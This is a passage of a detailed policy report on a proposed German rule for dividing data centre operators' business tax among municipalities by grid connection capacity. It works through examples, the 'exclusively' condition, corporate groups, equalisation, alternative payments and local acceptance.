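| Business tax today | €2,520,000 | €168,000 | €112,000 |
| Business tax under the bill | €252,000 | €2,032,800 | €515,200 |

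Both towns would gain under the bill, but A would gain far more. A now receives one and a half times as much tax as B, and this would rise to almost four times as much as B, which is close to the ratio of their capacities.

The tax office divides the company's whole profit in this way, whichever site earned it. If B's data centre were full of well-paying customers and A's were half empty, A would still receive 72.6 percent. Each town's income would also depend on what the company builds elsewhere. If the company opened a third data centre of 100 MW in another town, A's share of the capacity would fall from 80 to 40 percent. A's income would fall too, unless the new site raised the company's profit enough to compensate.

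### What the wind, solar and storage rules show

Lawmakers developed the nine-to-one formula from experience with wind power. The first special rule for wind farms, from 2009, divided three tenths of the base amount among municipalities by wages and seven tenths by the value of the company's fixed assets in each, as shown in its tax accounts. In 2013 parliament extended the rule to solar plants, at first only to new ones.

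Asset values proved an awkward measure because they fall every year as the company writes off its equipment. A town with old turbines lost its share to towns where the same company had just built new ones, even though the old turbines were still running. In 2021 parliament therefore replaced asset value with installed capacity and raised that factor's weight to nine tenths, leaving one tenth for wages. The government describes the data centre clause as comparable to the wind, solar and storage rules.

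Asset value would work even less well for data centres, because operators can write off servers very quickly. Suppose two data centres of equal size each have equipment that cost 100 million euros, but one is new and the other's equipment has lost 30 percent of its remaining value in each of three years. The older equipment would have a book value of 34.3 million euros, about a quarter of the total for both sites, and its town's share would be equally small. If capacity were used instead, the two towns would have equal shares.

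The wind rule is also the simplest explanation for the weights in the bill, since it uses the same weights and is in the paragraph just above the new clause. Yorizon and HOCHTIEF PPP Solutions had proposed these weights too, though with electricity use as the measure, but the government declares in the bill that lobbyists did not contribute significantly to its content.

The data centre clause differs from the energy rules in two ways. It would cover old and new sites alike from 2027, whereas solar plants that already existed in 2013 initially stayed under the old system. It would also use connection capacity, which the government defines as a figure in a contract, whereas the rule for wind turbines uses the installed capacity of machines already built. A data centre operator can sign for far more power than its first halls need.

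### Why the government chose capacity

The government justifies the rule by the burdens a data centre places on its host town: the effect on the townscape and landscape, the land it takes up, possible noise, and heavy demand for energy and water. The government argues that host towns bear most of these effects but often receive no share of the business tax because data centres are highly automated. This can make towns less willing to provide land.

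This reasoning goes further than the Federal Fiscal Court did in the wind farm case, when it refused to count effects on the landscape. Parliament can count them in a new rule, as it did for wind power.

The government favours connection capacity because the contract with the grid operator provides a figure that is clear, objectively verifiable and easy to use. A tax official needs only one number for each site and does not have to inspect the halls. One tenth still follows wages because the government also wanted to take the headquarters city's interests into account.

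The notes do not explain why the headquarters should get a tenth rather than, for example, the three tenths in the first wind rule. They also do not compare connection capacity with other possible yardsticks, and the government wrote "none" under the heading "alternatives".

### How should the tax office measure capacity?

The associations that commented in August supported a larger share for host towns but disagreed about how to measure capacity. This matters only where an operator has data centres in several towns. If it has just one data centre, practically all of its capacity is there by any measure, and the host town gets around nine tenths of the base amount.

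Bitkom's *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026) proposes using the rated IT load instead. This is the maximum load of servers, storage and network equipment that the building's power supply and cooling can handle. A European regulation from 2024 already defines it. Bitkom argues that value arises where an operator has built computing capacity, and that the contract with the grid operator can precede construction by many years. Its example is a site with a contract for 1,000 MW where the operator has so far built 250 MW.

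The effect on other towns could be large. Suppose the operator in Bitkom's example also has a finished data centre in a second town, with 250 MW both built and under contract. The contracts would total 1,250 MW, with 80 percent at the new site and 20 percent at the finished one. The town with the new site would receive 72 percent of the base amount and the other town 18 percent, although both have the same computing capacity built. If the tax office counted built capacity instead, each town would receive 45 percent.

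eco prefers connection capacity. It concedes that installed IT capacity might reflect a data centre's economic activity more accurately. But operators add and remove servers as demand changes, so towns and companies would find it harder to plan, and measuring the equipment would mean a lot of extra paperwork. The Spitzenverbände der gewerblichen Wirtschaft also support the government's choice. They call connection capacity simple and transparent to determine, and a fair reflection of the municipal resources that a data centre ties up.

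eco's objection does not quite fit Bitkom's proposal. Bitkom does not want to count the servers in the racks. The rated IT load depends on how the operator designed the building and changes only when the operator extends or refits it, so it would be about as stable as a grid contract. It is also closer to the precedent, since the wind rule counts turbines that exist.

On paperwork, eco has the stronger case, because the grid contract is current and two companies with opposing interests have signed it. Bitkom points out that the IT load is already in the design and permit documents, which the municipality usually has. But the tax office apportions the tax, and in small towns the district handles the building permit, so somebody would have to pass the figures on and check them. If an old data centre has changed hands and been refitted several times, the original permit may also no longer match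 the building.

The government's own definition of a data centre somewhat weakens its argument that the new rule is simple. A site counts as a data centre only if it has 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, so the tax office must know whether it does. A large campus obviously meets this threshold, but officials would still have to look at the equipment at sites close to it.

Connection capacity also slightly favours towns with inefficient data centres, because the connection has to supply the cooling as well as the servers. If two sites each have 50 MW of computing, but one needs 10 MW for cooling and other systems and the other needs 30 MW, the efficient site has only 43 percent of their combined connection capacity. If the rule used rated IT load instead, each site would have half.

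Operators would rarely find it worthwhile to order extra capacity in a town with a low multiplier, although doing so could in theory move part of the tax base there. Grid operators usually charge a one-off contribution for each kilowatt and have little capacity to spare. The company would also need an establishment in the town. One working hall would be enough for the whole contracted capacity to count, but a contract for an empty field would probably not be.

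It is also unclear which capacity would count under a flexible connection agreement. An operator may have a contract for 100 MW but be limited to 60 MW at certain times, or until the grid operator finishes a new line. The government's notes refer to the maximum under the contract, which suggests 100 MW, but they do not mention flexible agreements. These are likely to become more common as grid capacity runs short.

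### The case for electricity use

A third option is to use the electricity each data centre actually consumes. Bitkom, eco and the eight federations did not ask for this in August, but Yorizon included it in its formula. In the single-site example, its formula gave the host town 86.5 percent, compared with 91 percent under the bill.

Consumption is easy to measure, and an empty hall would count for almost nothing. That would solve the problem in Bitkom's example without anyone examining building plans. Consumption also tracks some local burdens more closely. A data centre at full load gives off more heat than a half-empty one, and its cooling works harder and may use more water.

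The drawback for towns is that consumption rises and falls with the operator's business. Suppose one operator has 50 MW of capacity in each of two towns. The older site runs at 80 percent of its capacity and the newer one, which does not yet have enough customers, at 30 percent. Dividing by consumption would give the older site's town 73 percent and the newer site's town 27 percent, while dividing by connection capacity would give each town half. The newer site's town would therefore get less while its residents are living with the building work and waiting for the promised revenue.

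Some operators can also move computing tasks from one site to another within minutes. They would normally do so for technical reasons or because power is cheaper elsewhere, but the town's tax income would move with the tasks.

The federations' remark about municipal resources supports using capacity rather than consumption as the yardstick, because no one else can use the land and power an operator has reserved, even if the operator is not using them yet. This argument is convincing for land but weaker for electricity, since the grid operator allocates the power and one substation often serves several municipalities. A large reservation in one town can leave a factory in the next town without a connection, and that second town would receive nothing under any of the three yardsticks.

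## Which operators and towns would the tax rule miss or leave worse off?

The new rule would apply only to businesses that run data centres and do nothing else. If the operator in the earlier example also sold software, the tax office would still divide its base amount by wages. The host town's share would stay at 10 percent, or 280,000 euros a year, instead of rising to 91 percent, or 2.55 million. Where the rule does apply, headquarters cities would lose revenue, and host towns may have to give up much of their gain through their state's equalisation system.

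### What does "exclusively" mean?

The clause covers businesses that "exclusively" (*ausschließlich*) operate data centres. The rules for wind, solar and storage contain the same word. In its notes on the 2027 tax bill, the federal government defines a data centre but does not say how much other business, if any, a qualifying company may do.

The definition of a data centre covers a structure or group of structures for housing, networking and running computer systems that store, process or distribute data, along with unspecified "connected activities". The installed computing equipment must have a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts. It does not matter who owns the servers, so a building full of customers' equipment can qualify. An ordinary head office cannot disqualify a company, because the government leaves a tenth of the base amount to be divided by wages so that the municipality where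 the company has its seat gets a share.

The size threshold could exclude a company from the tax rule because of one small site. Suppose an operator has one data centre with 10 MW of computing equipment and another with 400 kW. The smaller one is not legally a data centre, so on a literal reading the company does not operate data centres exclusively, and the wage rule would apply to all its sites. The tax authorities would probably try to avoid such an odd result, but the bill does not provide a way to do so. The same question arises when an operator opens a new building and has installed only a few servers by the end of the year.

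The rule is limited to specialised companies for a good reason. For example, an insurer with a taxable profit of 300 million euros would pay 42 million in business tax at a multiplier of 400 percent. Suppose it pays 500 million euros in wages, including 1 million at its own data centre in a small town, and that the data centre has a connection capacity of 10 MW while all its offices together have 5 MW. The town now receives 84,000 euros of the tax. Under the new formula it would receive about 25 million, although the insurer earns its money by selling policies. A strict limit prevents this, but it also excludes companies for which data centres are a large part of the business.

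### Which operators would qualify?

| Operator | Would the rule apply? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Pure colocation company | Yes | Whether side activities or very small sites would disqualify it |
| Cloud company that also sells software | No, if one company does both | Where running a data centre ends and another business begins |
| Manufacturer with its own data centre | No | Little |
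| Group taxed as one business | Probably not, if it has other business | Whether the test applies to the group or to each company |

Colocation is the clearest case, because the rule would divide only the profit of the company that operates the site. A bank that earns money with servers in a rented hall would still pay business tax under the wage rule. The case is important because Bitkom (2024) estimated that almost half of Germany's data centre capacity was in colocation sites, which about 10,000 companies used.

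Small sidelines could exclude even a colocation company from the rule. Andrea Lübcke, a Green member of the Bundestag from Brandenburg, warned in *Bündnisgrüne für Rechenzentrumseuro* (2026) that a company could drop out by supplying waste heat to homes or generating solar power. She thought that even a small kiosk for employees raised questions. Her concern about the kiosk is plausible because the trade tax act also uses "exclusively" in its relief for property companies, where a modest extra activity can make a company lose the whole relief.

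Waste heat is the most awkward of these examples because the government wants to require most new data centres to reuse some of their energy. A company could therefore fall outside the tax rule by complying with another law. A tax office could treat heat supply as a "connected activity", especially if the operator gives the heat away. This would be harder to argue if the operator sells heat at a profit or feeds solar power into the public grid. Parliament could resolve this by allowing side income up to a fixed percentage of revenue, as it has done for solar power in the property relief.

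Cloud companies are harder to classify. Renting out storage and computing power seems close to operating a data centre, while selling licences for accounting software is plainly another business. Many products fall in between, such as monthly subscriptions to accounting software that runs on the provider's own servers. According to eco, companies with any business activity besides running data centres fall outside the rule. On that reading, a provider that both runs the servers and sells the software would stay under the wage rule.

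A cloud group can also divide these activities among several companies. A company that only runs the group's data centres could meet the condition while the sister company that sells the software does not. The towns with data centres would then share the data centre company's tax by capacity, but that tax would cover only the profit that the group leaves in that company.

Manufacturers, banks and retailers that run their own data centres clearly do not qualify, because running data centres is not their business. The host town would receive only a small share of the company's business tax, based on the wages paid at the data centre. Public authorities and universities usually pay no business tax on their own computing centres, so the host town would get nothing under either formula.

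### What happens in a corporate group?

The trade tax act normally treats each company in a group as a separate taxpayer. A data centre subsidiary can therefore qualify even if its parent makes cars. This changes if the two form a tax group and the parent pays business tax on their combined profit.

*Nutzung von „Gewerbesteueroasen“ durch Konzerne in Deutschland* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) explains that the tax office works out each company's profit or loss separately, then adds the results, sets one base amount for the whole group and divides it according to wages.

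This makes it hard to apply the new rule to just one subsidiary. The tax office would have to separate the data centre company's part of the base amount from the rest, and the bill contains no procedure for that. The more natural reading is that the whole tax group must operate data centres exclusively. A group consisting only of data centre companies should then qualify, though this might be in doubt if its parent also managed other investments.

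The Federal Fiscal Court has dealt with a similar problem in the tax relief for property companies. PwC's *Versagung der erweiterten Kürzung im Organkreis beim sogenannten Weitervermietungsmodell* reports that the court refused the relief to some subsidiaries that let only their own property, even though they met the "exclusively" condition when considered individually. It did so because of the special features of a tax group. The case is only a rough guide, since that relief reduces the total tax whereas apportionment divides it among towns, but it shows that a subsidiary cannot count on being judged separately.

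The difference can be large. Suppose the operator in the example belongs to a group that pays 100 million euros in wages, including 1 million to staff in the host town. The group earns 160 million euros from its other businesses and 20 million from the data centre.

| | Host town's income when the data centre earns €20 million | Host town's income when it loses €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tax group, wage rule | €252,000 | €210,000 |
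| Separate company, new rule | €2,548,000 | €0 |

In profitable years the town would receive ten times as much from the separate company as from the tax group. In a loss year it would receive more from the tax group, because it would get 1 percent of the tax on the group's other businesses. A new data centre often makes losses at first, and in a tax group the parent can use them immediately to reduce its own tax. So the parent has a financial reason to choose the structure that will later leave the town with very little.

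### Could companies restructure to enter or avoid the rule?

Corporate groups have considerable freedom to avoid forming a tax group. A tax group requires a contract under which the subsidiary transfers its profit to the parent, and Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages points out that a corporate group can choose not to sign one. It can also set up the data centre company as a partnership, which cannot be a subsidiary in a tax group. An existing tax group is harder to leave, because the contract normally has to run for at least five years.

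A cloud company that wanted its data centres to qualify could move them into a separate company. It would have to transfer the servers, the grid contracts and perhaps the permits, and pay the new company for its services. If the new company had its only establishment in the host town, the town would receive all of its business tax, even without the new rule. But the amount would depend on the price paid for those services. A 5 percent margin on running costs of 40 million euros would earn the new company only 2 million, and the town would collect 280,000 euros, the same as it receives today. The town would gain only if the new company earned more than a tenth of the original 20 million.

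If the new company had data centres in several towns, the new rule would divide its tax among them by capacity. The software company would keep the rest of the profit, and its headquarters city would still collect the tax on it. A town should therefore ask how much profit the local company will earn, as well as whether it will qualify.

Some operators would prefer to stay outside the rule because it would raise their tax. The minimum multiplier is 200 percent, and in January 2026 the government proposed raising it to 280 percent from 2027. An operator might have its headquarters in a town with a multiplier of 280 percent and its data centre in one with 400 percent. In the example, it would pay 2.04 million euros a year under the wage rule and 2.72 million under the new one, so staying outside would save it 680,400 euros a year.

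If the tax office read "exclusively" very strictly, such an operator could escape the rule with a sideline as small as Lübcke's kiosk. A looser reading would keep companies with minor sidelines under the rule and make it harder to avoid. The authorities might treat an artificial sideline as abuse, but they would have to prove it case by case. A fixed limit on side income would prevent most of these disputes.

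A corporate group can also keep its data centre company within the rule but shift profit out of that company. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) lists leasing, lending, licensing and IT support among the services that groups can place in companies with few employees in low-tax towns. If the data centre company paid normal market prices for such services, the payments would legally reduce the profit that the host town can tax.

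Neither eco nor Bitkom, the two digital industry associations, asked in August for the rule to cover more companies. eco noted that it would leave out companies with other business but did not object. Bitkom focused on the measure used to divide the tax among towns and did not mention the "exclusively" condition. Their members may not mind much, because dividing the tax differently doesn't change an operator's total bill where the towns' multipliers are equal.

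Using IT load, the measure Bitkom prefers, would also make it riskier to widen the rule. Factories and offices have little or no IT load, but connection capacity gives them some weight because they also need electricity. If the insurer's tax were divided by IT load, the town with its data centre would receive nine tenths of it, almost 38 million euros.

### Which towns would lose?

The new formula gives a company's connection capacity nine times the weight of its wages. A town gains if its share of the capacity is larger than its share of the wages, and loses if it is smaller. The headquarters city usually loses, and in the example it would lose nine tenths of its revenue from the operator.

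A town could also lose if it has an operator's customer service centre but no data centre. If it had 20 percent of the operator's wages, its share would fall from 20 percent to about 2 percent. A town with an old data centre could lose too if the site had many technicians but a small grid connection. If it had 20 percent of the wages and 10 percent of the capacity, its share would fall from 20 to 11 percent.

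Big cities with both headquarters and data centres would gain tax from some operators and lose it from others. Frankfurt would receive less from operators based there that have sites in surrounding towns, but could receive more from companies that run data centres in Frankfurt and have their offices elsewhere. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on individual cities. The government does not plan to evaluate any part of the law, so it may also remain unclear how many operators the "exclusively" condition excludes.

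The rest of the 2027 tax bill would cost municipalities 900 million euros a year, which is about 11 euros per resident, or roughly 270,000 euros for an average town of 25,000 people. The host town in the example would still be much better off. A town of the same size without a data centre would lose the 270,000 euros and gain nothing, and a headquarters city would lose revenue through both the income tax cuts and the new apportionment.

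The municipal association DStGB (2026) said municipalities could not bear the bill's revenue losses and wanted them to receive a larger share of income tax and value-added tax, at least temporarily. A larger share would help all towns, whereas the data centre rule only moves money between them.

### How much would a host town keep?

A host town cannot spend all the additional tax it collects. It must first pay a levy to the federal and state governments, set at 35 percent of the town's share of the base amount whatever the multiplier. A town with a multiplier of 400 percent passes on 8.75 cents of every euro of business tax, and one with a multiplier of 280 percent passes on 12.5 cents. The federal government uses a similar proportion in its budget estimates. It expects a higher flat tax on small jobs, another part of the bill, to reduce business tax by 75 million euros, of which municipalities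 would bear 69 million.

The federal and state governments would gain nothing from the new apportionment. The host town in the example would pay 198,450 euros more through the levy, and the headquarters city would pay 198,450 euros less.

Equalisation between municipalities usually takes much more. Each state gives grants to towns whose tax revenue is low relative to their estimated needs, so a town's grant falls when its revenue rises. To keep towns from getting larger grants by setting low taxes, states generally calculate business tax revenue with a standard multiplier instead of the town's own. Most smaller towns also belong to a county (*Landkreis*), which charges them a levy based on their tax revenue and grants.

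The formulas differ by state. The next table uses invented but plausible figures: a standard multiplier of 380 percent, a grant covering 70 percent of the gap between a town's needs and its revenue, and a county levy of 35 percent. It starts with the host town's additional income under the bill.

| | Town that receives grants | Town too wealthy for grants |
|---|---|---|
| Additional business tax | €2,268,000 | €2,268,000 |
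| Levy for federal and state governments | –€198,450 | –€198,450 |
| Lower grant from the state | –€1,369,305 | €0 |
| Higher county levy | –€205,396 | –€684,653 |
| Remaining for the town | €494,849 | €1,384,897 |

The poorer town would keep about 22 percent of the additional tax and the wealthy one 61 percent. In some states, very wealthy towns also have to pay into the equalisation system, which would narrow the difference. States usually base grants on tax revenue from an earlier period, so the poorer town could have more money at first and then receive a smaller grant.

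Equalisation would also offset part of the loss for headquarters cities that receive grants, because their grants would rise when they lost business tax. A wealthy city would have to bear the loss itself. Other municipalities in the state or county can benefit from the money that the host town gives up, but the town may have less than the full 2.3 million euros extra to spend.

### What do the Greens propose instead?

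Katharina Dröge's strategy paper for the Greens in the Bundestag, *Souverän gegen Big Tech* (2026), proposed a broader change on 27 August, nine days after the finance ministry sent out its draft. The change would allocate the business tax of large businesses with few employees by electricity use as well as wages. The paper gives no percentages and does not require a company to operate only data centres.

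The proposal could reach some operators that the bill misses, depending on what "few employees" means. If it meant few employees at each site, a cloud company's data centre would qualify even if thousands of programmers worked elsewhere. If it meant few employees in the whole company, the same data centre would probably not qualify. Dröge would also have to prevent results like the one for the insurer, perhaps by applying electricity use only to the profit that the data centre earns.

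Such a rule would also be new in principle. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, when parliament introduced the special rule for wind farms, members discussed extending it to other power plants but not to land-intensive businesses in general. A general rule would avoid separate exceptions for each industry, but parliament would have to decide how to treat steelworks, cold stores and other large electricity users.

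On 6 November 2026, the Greens in Brandenburg proposed a fixed payment, called the "data centre euro", for cases where the host town does not benefit from the special apportionment rule. It would be 10,000 euros a year per megawatt of connection capacity, modelled on payments for wind and solar power, and would apply to new data centres from 300 kilowatts and to extensions. Only capacity that is ready for use and connected to the grid would count, not capacity that an operator has only reserved. The payment would require a state law, and the party planned to send the concept to the state government.

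If the data centre in the example had a capacity of 100 MW, the payment would be 1 million euros a year.

| | Host town's income before deductions | Increase over the wage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wage rule only | €280,000 | – |
| Wage rule plus data centre euro | €1,280,000 | €1,000,000 |
| New apportionment rule | €2,548,000 | €2,268,000 |

The payment would bring the town less than half as much extra income as the new rule, but the Brandenburg Greens do not want the payment to count in the equalisation system. If the state agreed, and the county levy also left it out, the town could keep the full million, twice what the poorer town in the equalisation example would keep from the new rule. The wealthy town would still do better with the new rule.

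The town would also receive the payment in years when the operator made a loss. Unlike a change in apportionment, the payment would be an extra cost for the operator. A 100 MW data centre running at 60 percent of capacity uses about 526 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the payment would add about 0.19 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is unlikely to decide whether a large project goes ahead, though operators might challenge a charge that applies only to some of them.

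A company could also avoid paying the data centre euro by moving its data centres into a subsidiary that qualifies for the new apportionment rule. If that subsidiary earned little profit, the town would receive a large share of a small tax bill and no data centre euro. The state could prevent this by guaranteeing the town 10,000 euros per megawatt in every case, minus the business tax it receives.

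Until such a payment exists, a town that the rule misses has to rely on the options in existing law, such as an agreement with the operator and the other municipalities. The hardship exception may help in one unusual situation. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages gives the example of an important site where a company permanently uses a large number of agency workers and no other staff, so the town receives no business tax. A data centre run entirely by outside staff might be similar, but it could fail to qualify because it needs so few people.

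Parliament could change the "exclusively" condition before it passes the bill. On 2 December, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026) still described the larger share for towns as a plan, though the Christian Democrat Thomas Jarzombek promised it would come.

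## Does a share of the tax win local consent?

Thomas Jarzombek, the parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, made his promise on 2 December 2026 at an AI conference of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. As Knauth (2026) reported in *KI-Konferenz des HPI*, he argued that the tax from data centres often goes to the cities where the corporations have their headquarters. He said approval for data centres would rise markedly if host towns received the tax instead and could build schools or sports facilities with it.

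The government had made the same case more drily in March. In its strategy, the Bundesregierung called the support of the municipality one of the decisive factors for any new industrial project, and said that economic incentives had to make data centres attractive to towns, residents and local businesses. The argument from revenue to consent has four steps:

1. Towns turn data centres down because they bear the burdens and see little of the revenue.
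2. The new apportionment rule brings them revenue.
3. Councils that expect revenue will draw up the local development plans that data centres need.
4. Residents who see what the money pays for will accept the buildings.

A single failure is enough to stop a share of the tax from winning local consent. A town may never get the money, or its council may want the project and lose the next election over it.

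### Is money the reason towns refuse?

A share of the tax is one reason for a town to consent. In Groß-Gerau, the council voted 18 to 14 against Vantage, and three changed votes would have reversed the result. A leading opponent complained that the tax would not stay in the town. But opponents also objected to the heat and the size of the halls, which a larger share of the tax would not have changed.

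Other towns agreed under the old rule. Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum im Spreewald* (2026) reported in September that Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, was building a data centre and nearby Luckau was planning one. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is the investor in Lübbenau and had builders on the site by mid-August, before the cabinet adopted the tax bill. A poor share of the tax evidently does not stop every project. The share probably matters most where a council is closely divided and undecided members can cite the revenue as a reason to support the project.

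Operators seem to think that towns' goodwill is worth lobbying for. In its Lobbyregister entry, Yorizon linked its proposal for dividing the tax to the aim of developing its sites in a way that is acceptable to municipalities.

### What the municipalities made of the plan

The Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund (2026), which represent the counties and mostly smaller towns, had proposed the rule before the finance ministry drafted it, in comments on another bill, the annual tax act for 2026. In their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* of 21 August, they welcomed the clause and considered the nine-to-one split appropriate. They could not see why the ministry had left it out of the annual tax act, where it would have fitted better. The Deutscher Städtetag, whose members include the big headquarters cities,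 did not sign the statement.

The two associations said the clause was only part of what was needed. They pointed out that data centres also need power lines and substations, so the federal and state governments should consider further payments like those for wind and solar power. They also wanted a provision for evaluating the rule in case host towns did not see the expected improvement, but the cabinet did not add one.

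The Landkreistag and the Städte- und Gemeindebund most sharply criticised the word "exclusively", which already limits the special rules for wind, solar and storage. They say energy companies have added tiny or absurd lines of business to escape those rules, sometimes in consultation with the municipality that hosts their headquarters. Running a larger canteen at the head office can be enough. The associations therefore want the law to say "almost exclusively".

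They named no companies and gave no numbers, and they represent the towns that lose from the practice. But their account matters for the government's argument because it concerns the rule on which the data centre clause is modelled, and a headquarters city has the same motive under that clause.

The same statement also calls for a nine-to-one split for public truck charging stations, which lends some support to the tax lawyers' worry that each exception will lead to demands for another.

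The associations gave no figure for what host towns would gain. They reminded the government that the coalition had promised in July to compensate municipalities for part of what the whole bill would cost them. Bolwin and colleagues estimated that data centres pay 27.3 million euros in the Frankfurt region. If data centres elsewhere paid at the same rate, all German municipalities together would collect about 80 million euros a year from data centres. That is a rough ceiling on the gain, because the new rule would shift only part of this revenue.

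Expectations were higher in Brandenburg. MOZ's *Rechenzentrum in Brandenburg* (2026), a regional newspaper report on how the towns and the state's digital minister, Benjamin Grimm, saw the plan, had a headline about a shower of tax money by law ("Steuer-Geldregen per Gesetz"). How much Lübbenau would receive depends on how the Schwarz Group organises its companies. The group's main business is retail, so the special rule could apply only if a separate company ran the data centre and nothing else.

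The Greens in Brandenburg proposed their per-megawatt payment to address this kind of gap. In the statement published by Lübcke, Clemens Rostock, the party's state chair, argued that towns need reliable income to adapt their infrastructure to data centres. Rostock asked the state government and the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats in the state parliament to take up the idea, under another name if they liked.

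### Would a council vote for money that comes later?

A council has to decide years before the first tax payment. Suppose the local development plan takes two years and construction another two, and the operator then makes losses for two years, as in the earlier example. The town would receive its first business tax in the seventh year after the council started the plan. Most German councils serve for five years, so the term of the councillors who put up with the protests and the building site would end before the revenue arrived.

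The amount is also uncertain, because business tax from a single company can swing widely. In Mainz, the vaccine profits of BioNTech, which has its headquarters there, lifted the city's receipts above a billion euros in 2021, but by 2024 the city was planning for deficits again. A data centre operator's profit is unlikely to move that much, but a small town has less to fall back on if it does. A town may also have to return money it has already budgeted, because the tax office can repay advance payments when a company's profit turns out lower than expected.

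Fixed payments avoid both problems. If the data centre in the earlier example had a capacity of 100 MW, the host town would collect about 2.1 million euros in business tax under the bill over the first five years of operation, before deductions. The Brandenburg Greens' payment would total 5 million euros over the same period, and the tax would not exceed it until the eighth year. Towns could not choose between the two, but the comparison explains why the associations asked for payments in addition to the tax.

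However, councils take this kind of risk whenever they open a commercial area, and many badly need the money. A town with a deficit may value even revenue far in the future if it would otherwise have to close a swimming pool.

Councils do not know today what share of the tax they will get. Under the wage rule, a host town's income can fall because the operator moves two technicians to another site. The bill would let a council estimate its share from the grid contracts before it votes, even if nobody can tell it what the profit will be.

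### What wind power can and cannot show

Wind power is the closest German comparison because towns with turbines have received both a share of business tax, under the special apportionment rule, and direct payments. Since 2021 the renewable energy act has allowed wind farm operators to pay nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A modern turbine that generates 15 million kilowatt-hours a year can therefore bring in up to 30,000 euros annually. This is shared among all municipalities with territory within 2.5 kilometres of the turbine, in proportion to the area affected.

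Some states went further and made payments compulsory. In 2019 Brandenburg introduced an annual charge of 10,000 euros per new turbine. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania has required developers since 2016 to offer nearby residents and municipalities a stake in new wind farms. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld that law in 2022, after a wind power company challenged it. The judges accepted that the state could reasonably expect financial participation to make people more willing to have turbines near them.

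This ruling would help a state that wanted to introduce a compulsory payment for data centres. It is weaker as evidence that such payments work, because lawmakers may act on a reasonable forecast without proving it first.

The national increase in wind power permits does not by itself show that payments to municipalities win local consent. German authorities permitted around 4 gigawatts of onshore wind in 2022 and around 14 in 2024, but in the same period the federal government required the states to designate land, declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest and simplified the permit procedures. Any of these changes could explain more of the increase than the payments do. A fair test would compare similar municipalities that differ only in whether they receive money, and even then the towns that signed payment agreements may already have been friendlier to wind power.

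Three differences also limit the comparison with data centres:

- Wind payments depend on electricity generated, so they start when the turbine does. Business tax depends on profit.
- Operators of subsidised turbines can recover the federal payment from the grid operator, and electricity customers or the federal budget ultimately bear the cost. A data centre operator would have to pay out of its own income.
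- Wind payments reach neighbouring municipalities. The data centre clause gives nothing to a village that lies 300 metres from the cooling units but on the wrong side of the municipal boundary.

The last difference could matter a lot, since people in the next village can also join a citizens' initiative and object to the plan. The bill does not require the host town to share any of its revenue, but the town can do so by contract, and Hesse wants to offer model clauses for this.

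If the associations are right that companies avoid the wind apportionment rule, some towns with turbines never received the tax that was supposed to win them over. Disappointing experience with wind power would then show how easily the revenue can fail to arrive, but it would be weak evidence about what the revenue can achieve when it does.

### What residents worry about

Jarzombek gave his speech as reservations about data centres were growing. Knauth describes residents' fears that the centres will put heavy demands on power grids and water while creating hardly any jobs. More tax revenue for the municipality addresses only the concern about jobs, and only indirectly.

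Surveys suggest that most Germans do not oppose data centres in principle. For Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), the association's research company telephoned 1,006 people aged 16 and over in July and early August. Asked to imagine a new data centre where they live, 66 percent were positive, including 40 percent who were very positive, and 25 percent were negative. However, 88 percent thought that data centres use too much energy. At least 54 percent must therefore have been positive despite thinking this, so concern about energy use does not necessarily lead people to oppose a local data centre.

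Bitkom represents the industry. Its survey question named no site, size or operator, so respondents could picture an unremarkable building on an industrial estate. Bitkom itself warns that the result does not mean people will welcome every project. Bitkom also did not ask whether tax revenue would change anyone's mind. The interviews ended more than a week before the finance ministry sent out its draft, so the tax clause can hardly explain the high approval.

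A quarter of the population is also more than enough to stop a project. In a town with 20,000 adults, that is 5,000 people, and a few hundred can fill a council meeting. People who live near the site have much stronger reasons to attend than other residents, because the noise and the view of a 25-metre hall affect only their neighbourhood, while the tax share is spread thinly over the whole town.

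People's conditions come out more clearly in figures published by AlgorithmWatch (2025), a Berlin organisation that campaigns for accountable use of algorithms:

| Statement about data centres | Share of respondents in Germany |
|---|---|
| Worried about the effect on their own water supply | 57 percent |
| Worried about the effect of water use on surrounding ecosystems | 63 percent |
| Should be built only if they run on renewable energy | 69 percent |
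| Should be built only if new renewable sources are created for them | 66 percent |
| Should be built even if they run on fossil fuels | 20 percent |

More than three quarters also wanted operators to be more open about their data centres. AlgorithmWatch is critical of the industry and Bitkom is part of it, but the two sets of answers are consistent. Many people accept data centres if conditions on water and energy are met.

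Jarzombek replied to both points, saying that closed cooling circuits reduce water consumption to almost nothing and that large data centres would have to run entirely on renewable energy from 2028. The reply on water is convincing for a new data centre with that kind of cooling, though such systems often need more electricity in hot weather. The reply on energy is less convincing. In March the Bundesregierung still gave 1 January 2027 as the date from which operators must cover all their consumption with renewable power, and explained that they have to do so only on an accounting basis. An operator can meet that duty with certificates from existing wind farms, which would not satisfy the 66 percent who want new ones.

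The Bundesregierung also noted that some companies want to use fossil energy where the grid cannot supply enough. If they do, German towns that approved a quiet data centre could end up with a small power station next to it and the gas turbine noise that helped turn many Americans against data centres.

Electricity prices are harder to deal with locally. Germany has a single wholesale price zone, so if a data centre's demand raises prices, it raises them for customers throughout the country. The host town cannot compensate them, and its own residents would bear no more of the increase than people in Hamburg or Munich. Prices may therefore matter less in German local disputes than in American ones, although extra costs for regional grids could still raise local bills.

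### What happened in Loudoun County

Loudoun County in Virginia, outside Washington, has gone further with data centres than any German town is likely to. It has around 200, more than any other place of its size in the world. The county taxes the servers every year on their value, whether or not the operator makes a profit. According to a December 2024 study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which examines policy for the state legislature, data centres provided 31 percent of local revenue in the county most dependent on them. Loudoun used part of the money to lower its property tax rate repeatedly, so homeowners could see the benefit on their tax bills.

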